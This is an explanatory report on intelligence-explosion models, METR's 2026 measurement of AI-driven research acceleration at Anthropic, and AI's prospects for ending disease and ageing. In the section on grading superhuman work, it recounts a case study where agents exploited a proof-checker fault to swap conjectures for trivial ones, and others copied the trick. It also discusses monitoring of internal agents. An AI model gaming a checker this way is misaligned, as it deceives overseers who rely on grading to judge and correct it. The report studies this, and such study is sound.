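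Hanson's version is gradual only compared with Yudkowsky's, since an economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. The practical difference is that Yudkowsky expected one system to gain most of the power, while Hanson expected many systems and owners to share it.

Yudkowsky and Hanson were each partly right about how AI developed. Fairly simple learning methods produced broad abilities, as Yudkowsky's view suggested. But they needed a large share of humanity's written knowledge and computers that cost billions of dollars, which fits Hanson's view better. Several companies now sell models of similar strength. They also keep stronger models private, so outsiders cannot easily tell how far ahead the leader is.

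### Bostrom's formula

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* reduced the question to a fraction:

speed of improvement = effort / resistance

Effort, which Bostrom calls "optimization power", is the amount of skilled work that goes into improving the system. Resistance, which he calls "recalcitrance", is how much of that work each further gain requires. If a company doubles its effort while the remaining problems become twice as hard, progress continues at the same speed.

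Bostrom argued that a system's ability could rise rapidly once it does most of the work of improving itself, because the effort going into its improvement then grows with its ability. If its resistance to improvement stays the same, the system improves at a rate proportional to its ability, which is exponential growth, and if resistance falls it improves faster still. Bostrom called a rise over decades or centuries slow and one over minutes, hours or days fast. He thought an explosive rise more likely than a slow one.

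The formula is true almost by definition, since resistance is whatever number makes the equation hold. It is useful only if someone measures how effort and resistance change.

### Tenfold growth a year

Growth in effective compute is the easiest part to measure. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends:

- Computing power per dollar grows 1.5 times a year, as it has for six decades.
- Spending on AI hardware grows 2.5 times a year.
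- Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result about 3 times a year.

The product is 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to 10 because each factor is uncertain. Some recent estimates put the algorithmic gain at 6 times a year, which alone would raise the total to 22.5. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reach a total of more than 30 by also counting improvements made after pretraining, such as better use of tools.

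Ten years at tenfold growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion. A company that can run one copy of a model today could then run ten billion copies, more than the number of people alive. Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of a fixed piece of AI work to fall at least fourfold a year even if spending stopped growing. At a fourfold annual fall, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten. Almost anyone could then afford AI work that only the largest companies can afford now, although no system would have become more intelligent.

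MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this growth with human research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the research effort AI systems can supply grows about 25-fold a year, because the hardware grows 2.5-fold and its efficiency tenfold. At that rate, AI that contributed 1% as much as human researchers would contribute a quarter as much a year later and six times as much after two years. They do not expect the trend to last, because they think the largest training runs can grow only about another 10,000-fold before reaching limits on electricity and other constraints. Algorithms might improve a thousandfold over the same period. Together, these gains would amount to about fivefold growth a year over a decade.

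### Four routes beyond human level

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which developers can follow at the same time. The most familiar is scaling: larger models, more data and more computing time for each answer. Performance has risen fairly predictably with scale, but extra computing power is wasted without good methods for using it, such as the selective search of chess programs. A company with an AGI could also run millions of copies at many times human speed. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that the copies together would fall short of superintelligence, even if no single copy were smarter than a person.

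New methods are another route. Some would extend the present approach, for example by letting a model keep learning after its training ends. Others would replace it, perhaps with different hardware and a different way of learning. Nobody can forecast when someone will think of one.

Superintelligence might also come from a collective of AI agents. Companies already solve problems that no employee could solve alone, and agents could divide work through markets or under central direction. Large organisations need layers of managers partly because a chief executive cannot talk to everyone, whereas an AI in that position could. But much of the benefit of human teams comes from their members knowing different things, and it is unclear how much copies of one model gain from working together beyond saving time.

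The last route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better programs and chips or produces better training data. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by generating its own training data. It used search to find better moves than its neural network suggested, trained the network on those moves, and repeated the process. Specialisation can have a similar effect by freeing resources for further progress. Genewein and colleagues argue that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt to survive.

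### What could slow it down

Genewein and colleagues also list seven bottlenecks and what might overcome each.

| Bottleneck | How it could slow progress | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good human text runs out, perhaps this decade | Simulations, practice, and the best of the models' own output |
| Money and resources | Investment, chips and electricity cannot keep growing as fast | Income from AI, more efficient methods, new infrastructure |
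| Neural networks | The present approach stops short of AGI | New methods, which weaker AI could help to find |
| Harder research | Each discovery takes more effort than the last | Huge numbers of AI researchers, better choice of experiments |
| Human concepts | Models trained on human ideas cannot form new ones | Learning directly from the world, large collectives |
| Evaluation | Nobody can grade superhuman work quickly and reliably | Graders that use AI, open-ended goals such as scientific progress |
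| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits on development | Economic and military competition |

To illustrate the problem of human concepts, they imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but containing only the science known before Newton. They think the model would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. The mathematical proofs of 2026 do not settle whether a model could invent new physical concepts, since they mostly answered existing questions. Even if a model did, somebody would have to test the concept, and many experiments cannot be sped up.

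Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, trace several of these bottlenecks to one cause, a shortage of verifiable feedback from the real world. Their example is an agent that buys supplies in six steps, from finding a seller to checking the delivery. If each step works 90% of the time, the purchase succeeds only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). They propose using commercial supply networks for training, because a payment or a delivery shows whether the agent succeeded. Both work for Alibaba, which runs marketplaces for such purchases.

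### The condition for an explosion

Whether recursive self-improvement speeds up or fades depends on a race between two of these effects, the growing number of AI researchers and the growing difficulty of research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the condition in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Suppose that AI does all the research and runs on a fixed stock of chips. Efficiency here means how much research those chips can do in a month. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total research ever done doubles. Then:

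1. To double efficiency, the total research done has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before.
2. After each doubling, the same chips do twice as much research a month.
3. The time that each doubling takes therefore changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) / 2.

If r is greater than 1, the workforce doubles while the work needed grows by a smaller factor, so each doubling is quicker than the last. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer.

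For example, suppose the AI systems do the work of 1,000 people, on average, during the first doubling, which takes six months and therefore 6,000 person-months of work. During the second doubling, they do the work of 2,000 people. If the second doubling requires 9,600 person-months, it will take 4.8 months, 0.8 times as long as the first. If it requires 14,400, it will take 7.2 months, 1.2 times as long. A thousandfold gain takes ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and the table shows how long they would take.

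| Each doubling takes | Value of r | Time to a 32-fold gain | Time to a thousandfold gain | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times as long as the last | 1.5 | 20 months | 27 months | 0.8 months |
| As long as the last | 1 | 30 months | 60 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 times as long as the last | 0.8 | 45 months | 156 months | 31 months |

A modest difference in r changes the result from a little over two years to thirteen. The difference would also be hard to notice early on, because the first two doublings take 10.8 months in the top row and 13.2 in the bottom one. By the time anyone could be confident that progress was following the top row, doublings would be taking only weeks.

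A thousandfold gain in efficiency is not the same as a thousandfold gain in intelligence. The calculation also keeps r constant, though r must eventually fall as programs approach the best possible efficiency.

Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to allow for these uncertainties in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). Their central guess for r was 1.2, but they considered anything from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible. They estimated about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

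### Do ideas run out too fast?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion have not justified anything like the growth they predict. Good ideas get harder to find in most fields. He also argues that machines have often needed exponentially more computing power to make steady gains at tasks such as chess, so intelligence need not grow as fast as computing power.

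The usual evidence for his first point comes from computer chips. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up the historical rate of progress took about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Chip research clearly became harder, but an 18-fold increase is only slightly more than four doublings, while computing power per dollar, growing by a factor of 1.5 a year, doubles about 23 times in four decades. This implies an r of more than 5. Diminishing returns are therefore compatible with an explosion, and Thorstad's opponents need only show that returns diminish slowly enough. The chip figures cannot show that for AI software, and better chips require factories as well as ideas.

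Genewein and colleagues reply that the supply of researchers would change too. Training 18 times as many human scientists takes years and costs a great deal. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial scientists at the same cost after little more than a year.

Thorstad's point about computing power and intelligence is harder to answer. Eth and Davidson's model shows when AI research would accelerate, but not how capable the resulting systems would be. Progress could meet the condition for an explosion and still produce a system only modestly better at tasks where each improvement takes ten times the computing power.

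### Researchers without enough chips

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A thousand times as many researchers sharing the same chips could propose a thousand times as many experiments but could not run them all. Whether this limit would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied whether a shortage of computing power would prevent such an explosion, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They got opposite answers from two reasonable models. In the first, researchers could replace computing power fairly easily. The second allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, and in it more researchers were of little use without more computing power, and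 vice versa.

A formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt takes a middle position:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under Greenblatt's formula, a thousand times as much labour with a fixed stock of chips would make progress about 45 times as fast. In the top row of the earlier example, each doubling required 1.6 times as much work as the last but came with twice the research capacity. Under the formula, twice the labour gives only 1.46 times the capacity, so each doubling would take 9% longer than the last, and the thousandfold gain would take about 92 months instead of 27.

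Better algorithms can also make experiments cheaper, which would restore some of the lost speed. This helps if researchers can learn what they need from small models, but much less if they can't trust an idea until it works in the largest one. Whitfill and Wu's two models differ on this point.

### Grading work that nobody can match

A self-improving system also needs a way to tell whether each change was an improvement. People can grade work that is worse than their own, and computers can check proofs and run programs. Neither method works well for, say, a superhuman plan for reorganising a hospital, which might take years to show results.

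Poor grading can misdirect the whole process. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found that a fault in the proof checker let it swap a problem for a trivial one. Others copied the trick, much as the agents in Vaid's experiments copied accepted cheats. Training the next model on the accepted "proofs" would have taught it to exploit the checker rather than do mathematics. But some agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The study's researchers think these agents could have contained the problem if they had been able to impose penalties.

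Self-improvement may therefore go much faster in mathematics and programming than in other fields. Much of AI research is programming, so AI could still improve a great deal before poor grading stopped it.

### METR's measurements inside Anthropic

The best evidence about the feedback comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR investigated at Anthropic's invitation from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, staff surveys, and records of its spending on running agents. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

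METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and if so, whether AI was the cause. It concluded that by October 2026 the models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though different methods gave different figures.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
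| Anthropic's capability index, with unreleased models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes other companies' models | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, in its report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |

A speed-up of 1.9 means that Anthropic made about two years of progress in one, measured at its earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

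METR said the doubling may overstate the change, because the index relies on tasks that are easy to check and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. The doubling could also understate the change, because some growth rates had risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated what new models can do in practice. METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it was not confident of this because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

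Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could have given others "a roadmap" for going faster (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

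METR reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in August and found that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public version put the speed-up below a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low.

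### How much faster the researchers must be

If the speed of overall progress has doubled, AI must have more than doubled the speed of the researchers. As Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), researchers improve algorithms, while much of the growth in effective compute comes from buying more chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute normally grows 11.25-fold a year, so at twice the normal speed it would grow 127-fold (11.25 × 11.25). Hardware would still supply only 3.75-fold growth (1.5 × 2.5), so algorithms would have to improve 34-fold in a year instead of threefold. This is about three times their normal speed, close to Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3.

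Better algorithms also require computing power for experiments, not just labour. If the two matter equally, making algorithms improve three times as fast with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. Cotra is uncertain how much of the speed-up comes from AI, so she estimates a range of four to nine times as much. She then raises the figure to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

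Anthropic's employees gave a similar answer in informal polls, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and faster individuals do not make a whole company equally fast. Kwa (2026), also of METR, instead used the amount of code Anthropic's contributors added per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Some colleagues disagreed.

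In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks these calculations overstate AI's contribution. A company whose researchers become faster has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, which is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out as the cause. Under Greenblatt's formula, improving algorithms 2.5 times as fast takes more than five times as much labour if computing power stays the same, but only 2.5 times as much if both grow together. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration then falls below half. If so, further acceleration would depend on buying chips as well as on better AI, and would be closer to ordinary industrial growth than to a self-sustaining explosion.

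### Anthropic's measures of automated research

In September, Anthropic published estimates that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August and taken part in more than 90%, according to Infobae. The share Claude led had been under 1% in February. Anthropic calculated these shares from its own models' ratings, so they are not precise measurements.

The 26% is too small to explain a doubling by itself. If it is a share of working time, then even if Claude did that part instantly, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of only 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35 times. Most of the effect would have to come from the work that people still lead with Claude's help. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant.

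The company also measured how well it supervises its agents. More than 30,000 research and engineering agents were working at once on its internal platform. Its monitoring systems blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, and later checks flagged one or two cases per thousand. The low blocking rate is reassuring only if the monitors catch most misconduct, because monitors that missed it would also block few decisions. In one week of July, safety work used 6% of the computing power for AI research.

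Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as AI making capabilities advance twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Under the policy, a speed-up counts whether the company expects it or observes it. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. On 10 November the company announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

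### The forecast of November 2026

On the same day, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow AI development a great deal. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

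Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so anyone who distrusts such estimates also has reason to distrust the forecast. Automating research is also less demanding than beating experts at everything. AI could get from the first to the second within months only if r were well above 1 or the first fully automated researchers were unusually close to superhuman at other work.

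Cotra notes that if the acceleration continued, superintelligence would arrive within a year. This assumes that the speed-up compounds. In her model, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice the old rate, because ideas get harder to find. So if Anthropic's models are still improving at about that rate at the end of 2027, even though the AIs doing the research are much more capable, diminishing returns will have cancelled most of the feedback. A rise to four times the old rate without a matching increase in computing power would be strong evidence that r is above 1.

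## Whether such systems could end disease, ageing and death (the hope since 2004 and its tests)

Many people who expect AI to speed up research think medicine will gain the most. According to The Week, Demis Hassabis argues that AGI will bring "an era of maximum human flourishing" in which disease and poverty disappear. In April 2025 he told CBS's *60 Minutes* that the end of disease might be within reach in about a decade. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that AI could help double the human lifespan. Ray Kurzweil expects medicine to start cancelling out the effects of ageing in the early 2030s.

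These forecasts mix different claims. Curing diseases removes causes of death one at a time, while the body goes on ageing. Slowing ageing would make a person of 70 as healthy as a person of 60 is now. Reversing ageing would return an old body, or at least an old organ, to a younger condition.

Ending death is a much larger claim than ending disease or ageing, because a person who never aged could still die in an accident. *Should we treat aging as a disease?* quotes a definition of "medical immortality" as a state in which neither disease nor age can kill people, though "plainly we can still be killed". Some people hope to survive accidents by copying their minds into a computer and keeping backups. Genewein and colleagues do not assume that even a superintelligence could upload a human brain. If one could, philosophers would still disagree about whether the copy was the same person or a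 new person with the same memories. If the scan left the patient alive, both the patient and the copy would remember having been the patient, and the patient would still die eventually.

### How the risk of death grows with age

An adult's risk of dying within a year doubles roughly every eight years. The British actuary Benjamin Gompertz described this kind of growth in 1825. In a rich country the yearly risk is about 0.07% for a young adult, so a simple version of his rule, starting at age 30, is

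yearly risk at age x = 0.07% × 2^((x − 30)/8).

This gives about 0.9% at 60 and 5.3% at 80. Real death rates do not follow the formula exactly, especially at very high ages, but it is close enough to show how much difference each of the four claims would make if true.

Halving the risk at every age gives everyone the risk of a person eight years younger, and therefore adds only about eight years of life. More generally, if a share s of the risk remains, then

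years gained ≈ 8 × log₂(1/s).

If cancer caused a quarter of deaths at every age, curing it would leave s at 0.75 and add about 3.3 years. Cures that prevented three quarters of all deaths would add 16 years. The gains are this small because an 80-year-old who survives cancer still has a high risk of dying soon from something else.

The table applies the formula to a person of 30.

| Change from age 30 onwards | Average age at death |
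|---|---|
| None | 79 |
| Risk halved at every age | 87 |
| Risk reduced tenfold at every age | 106 |
| Risk reduced a thousandfold at every age | 159 |
| Ageing at half speed (risk doubles every 16 years) | 114 |
| No further ageing | about 1,460 |

Medicine that made people a thousand times less likely to die at every age would add only about 80 years to their lives. Halving the speed of ageing would add more than four times as many years as halving the risk of death. Stopping ageing would add far more, because the risk would no longer rise with age. At a constant yearly risk of 0.07%, a person could expect to live about another 1,430 years. Nick Bostrom weighs possible gains of this kind against the risk of a catastrophe when he considers how quickly to develop AI.

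Fight Aging!'s *Where Does the 5000 Year Life Span Figure Come From?* compares people who do not age to radioactive atoms, which have a half-life. If 0.07% of people died each year, the average life span would be 1,400 years, but half would die within 990 years and about 3% within the first 50. If safer roads and fewer suicides halved the remaining risk, the average would double.

### De Grey's escape velocity

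Nobody expects a single treatment to stop ageing completely. Aubrey de Grey, an ageing researcher then at Cambridge, originated the argument that people might get there in stages. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) commented on a radio debate between the biologist David Sinclair and the bioethicist Leon Kass. Kass feared that research would extend life without limit. Sinclair thought this a false alarm, because medicine could lengthen life only modestly, perhaps by 30%. De Grey wanted the outcome Kass feared and agreed that it would happen, because a modest success would encourage people to go much further.

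De Grey reasons that the first treatments need not work very well. If one gives a 60-year-old another 30 years, researchers have 30 years to improve it before that patient needs the next. The next must be better, because by then the patient will have accumulated the kinds of damage that the first could not repair. De Grey called the necessary rate of improvement escape velocity. According to Fight Aging!'s *Radical Life Extension, Step by Step*, Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman described the same process in *Fantastic Voyage* as "a bridge to a bridge to a bridge".

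Suppose medical progress takes g years off everyone's biological age each calendar year. People then age by only 1 − g years a year, and their risk of death doubles every 8/(1 − g) years. If g is 0.25, or three months a year, the risk doubles every 10.7 years. If g is 0.9, it doubles every 80 years. If g is 1, it stops rising, which is escape velocity.

A person who reaches escape velocity late keeps a higher risk of death. At 50 the formula gives a yearly risk of about 0.4%. Someone who stayed at that level could expect another 250 years, but would have only a 2% chance of reaching 1,000. In Fight Aging!'s *Rafal Smigrodzki on Actuarial Escape Velocity* (2005), de Grey accepted a critic's calculation along these lines, but replied that he had never predicted people would stay at the risk of a 50-year-old for long. The very long lifespans he predicts therefore require medicine to reverse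 ageing, not merely halt it in middle age.

De Grey (2007), in *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*, thought that complete control over ageing would take centuries. He expected "something functionally equivalent" within a few decades, once treatments could give middle-aged people 30 extra years of youthful life. He had been more specific at a conference in 2005. De Grey (2006), in *Modest and dramatic human life extension*, wrote that researchers might need as little as a decade to develop the full set of treatments in mice, if they had enough money, and perhaps only a couple of decades more to adapt it for people. That implied treatments for mice by about 2015 and for people by about 2035. The best mouse results of 2026 are far more modest than he had in mind.

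Kurzweil told *The Guardian* in 2024 that he expected escape velocity in the early 2030s. He added that it would not guarantee living for ever, because accidents would still happen.

### How far away is it?

Bostrom (2005) noted in *Recent Developments in the Ethics, Science, and Politics of Life-Extension* that the highest national life expectancy had risen by a steady three months a year for 150 years. Griffin (2026) reports in *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean* that Sinclair still used that figure in a November 2026 podcast. Longevity escape velocity requires a gain of twelve months a year, so by that figure progress would have to be four times as fast.

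Recent measurements suggest a larger gap. In *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) tracked life expectancy in 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019. By the end, it was rising by only 55 days a year for men and 35 for women. To gain a full year every year, it would have to rise about seven times as fast for men and ten times as fast for women. Even that might not be enough, because these figures are for life expectancy at birth, and preventing deaths among the young does not help someone who is already 70.

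S. Jay Olshansky, an epidemiologist at the University of Illinois Chicago, thinks the slowdown reflects a biological limit. In 1990 he argued that life expectancy would not go much above 85. In 2024 he and his colleagues published *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the 21st Century*, which examined the eight countries where people live longest, along with Hong Kong and the United States. Life expectancy in the longest-lived populations had risen by only six and a half years on average since 1990, according to the University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. ABC News' *Don't expect human life expectancy to grow much more, researcher says* reports that the pace slowed from about two and a half years a decade in 1990 to one and a half in the 2010s.

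Olshansky's team calculated how long Japanese women would live under radical life extension. About one in five would pass 120, and 6% would reach 150. The oldest person on record died at 122. In *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, Olshansky told Scientific American that he hoped readers would call these scenarios "ridiculous", although his team's paper had not.

His explanation fits the arithmetic of the doubling risk. Most of the easy gains came from saving children, which adds decades to each life saved. Treating the diseases of old people one at a time adds much less, and Olshansky calls such treatments a "temporary survival Band-Aid" in Live Science's *Life expectancy is increasing at a slower rate this century*. Researchers who study whole generations have also lowered their expectations. In a group of high-income countries, life expectancy rose from 62 years for people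 born in 1900 to 80 for those born in 1938. A study described by INED, the French institute for demographic research, found that no generation born since then is likely to live to 100 on average. Even if adult survival improved twice as fast as the researchers predict, life expectancy would rise more slowly than it did for the generations born between 1900 and 1938.

Bonnet and colleagues found that gains in life expectancy in Western Europe slowed most in the regions where life expectancy was lowest. Men's gains in those regions fell from 129 days a year in the 1990s to 59 in the 2010s, while in the top tenth of regions they fell only from 90 to 77. This pattern does not fit a biological limit so well, because a limit should slow gains in the longest-lived places first. Much of the slowdown came from deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, when hardly anyone is near the maximum human lifespan.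 Poor health in middle age would explain this better than a biological limit.

William Mair, who studies the biology of ageing at Harvard, pointed out in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024) that nobody had used a treatment designed to slow human ageing during the years Olshansky examined. We therefore cannot tell from past death rates whether such a treatment would work. Olshansky more or less agrees. He calls the limit on life expectancy "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and wants more research on ageing itself.

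Animal experiments give some reason to think such research could succeed. Silencing one gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan, according to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*. Mice and flies that eat 20 or 30% less live longer and get the diseases of old age later. In *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, Blagosklonny (2021) argues that treating one disease after another raises the average lifespan but not the maximum, whereas slowing an animal's ageing raises both. But worms live only a few weeks, and a method that doubles their lifespan may do much less for humans, who can already live for eighty years.

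### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* bases its argument on "powerful AI" rather than on the human researchers and money that de Grey's depended on. Amodei defines powerful AI as systems more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies and working much faster than people. He predicts that they would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He expects the results to include treatments for nearly all infections, the end of most cancers and a lifespan of about 150 years.

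His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Much of the progress in biology comes from a small number of broad discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR.
2. A tiny number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck.
3. Many discoveries could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR for about 25 years before anyone saw that it could edit genes.
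4. A very large number of highly skilled AI researchers could therefore make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

The argument depends most on its second step, because more talent would add little if discoveries came from luck or slow accumulation. Lockwood, commenting on the essay, finds it "a powerfully compelling argument". But the same few people may succeed repeatedly partly because success brings them the best laboratories and students, and AI could not copy that advantage as easily as skill.

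Amodei's case for 150 years is weaker. In a passage quoted in AI for Less Suffering, he writes that life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to about 75, so another doubling would be "on trend". The first doubling came largely from keeping children alive, a gain that can't be repeated. By the formula above, raising the average to 150 would require either making the risk of death 400 to 500 times lower at every age or slowing ageing to about a third of its present speed. Nothing in the 20th century slowed ageing nearly that much.

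Amodei's forecast cannot be judged yet, because its 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI arrives. In 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that this could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further. If it arrived in 2027, the compressed century would end between 2032 and 2037. Hassabis's decade runs until about 2035, but it will be hard to say whether he was right, since "ending disease" could mean anything from having some treatment for every illness to nobody falling ill.

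### A drug that AI found and designed

The most advanced test of AI in medicine is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. This disease of old age scars the lungs until the patient can no longer breathe properly. Existing drugs slow the scarring but do not reverse it. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to develop drugs, used one program to rank possible causes of the scarring and identified a protein called TNIK, which nobody had previously linked to fibrosis. Another program then generated molecules to block TNIK, and the company developed one of them into rentosertib.

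*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that getting from the target to a molecule ready for safety testing took about 18 months. In *AI Meets IPF*, the company's researchers report that it now takes them an average of 13 months from the start of a project to reach that stage, compared with two and a half to four years in the rest of the industry.

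After a safety trial in 78 healthy people, Insilico tested rentosertib on 71 patients in China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the design. Researchers randomly divided the patients into four roughly equal groups. For 12 weeks, three groups took different doses of the drug and the fourth took a placebo. The researchers measured how much air each patient could breathe out after a full breath.

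| Group | Average change after 12 weeks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 60 mg once a day | +98.4 ml | 10.9 to 185.9 |
| Placebo | −20.3 ml | −116.1 to 75.6 |

AJMC's *AI Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports these figures and adds that the results on quality of life were largely inconclusive. An improvement is unusual because the disease normally gets steadily worse, but each group had only about 18 patients. A rough calculation from the two intervals puts the difference between the groups at 119 ml, with an interval from about −11 to 248 ml, so chance could still explain it.

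A much larger trial began in September 2026. For a year, 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals will take either rentosertib or a placebo, and researchers will compare how quickly their lung function declines, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, expects approval to take three to four years from the trial's start "under favorable conditions" (Insilico Medicine, 2026), so patients could not buy the drug before about 2029.

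AI has thus saved one to three years early in drug development, but most of the time is spent later, on testing. As Amdahl's law describes for computer programs, speeding up one stage can save no more than the time that stage takes. If finding a molecule takes three years and testing it takes nine, finding it instantly would still leave nine years of testing. AI would help far more by finding molecules that are less likely to fail, since most drugs that enter human trials never reach patients. Rentosertib is only one drug, so it cannot show whether AI does this.

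Insilico also reports that patients who took the drug had a lower biological age according to six "ageing clocks", which are programs that estimate a person's age from molecules in the body. Nobody has yet shown that lowering these readings makes people live longer. A treatment might change the molecules a clock measures without affecting ageing itself.

### Making old cells young

Rentosertib treats one disease, while other research aims to reverse ageing itself. The most ambitious of this work builds on a discovery published in 2006 by the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka, who found four genes that turn an adult cell back into a stem cell, which can develop into many other kinds of cell. A body could not survive this happening everywhere, because its skin, nerve and other cells would lose their specialised types. Researchers therefore try partial reprogramming, which switches the genes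 on for a short time in the hope of making a cell younger without changing its type.

The theory behind this is that ageing is largely a loss of information. Nearly every cell in the body has the same genes, and chemical marks on the DNA determine which ones each cell uses. These marks blur over a lifetime. In 2004 Sinclair thought only modest gains were possible. In a statement from Life Biosciences (2026), the company he co-founded, he now says that ageing comes mostly from this loss and "not irreversible damage". If he is right, cells might still contain what they need to recover.

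In 2020 his laboratory at Harvard used three of the four genes, leaving out the one most closely tied to cancer, and restored sight in mice with damaged optic nerves. Life Biosciences first gave the treatment to a person in June 2026. *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) explains that a doctor injects the eye with a virus that carries the genes into the nerve cells connecting the eye to the brain. The genes work only while the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline. The company plans to treat up to 12 people with glaucoma, and later some with another disease of the optic nerve.

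By October, Life Biosciences had results from three people with glaucoma, whom it had followed for 56 days. The company said none had a serious side effect, and two could detect fainter lights than before at 28% or more of the points in a standard eye test. The trial's safety board allowed a higher dose. There was no comparison group, and people often do better on such a test the second time, so the improvement may not come from the treatment. The trial was designed to look for harm, and the early signs on safety are good.

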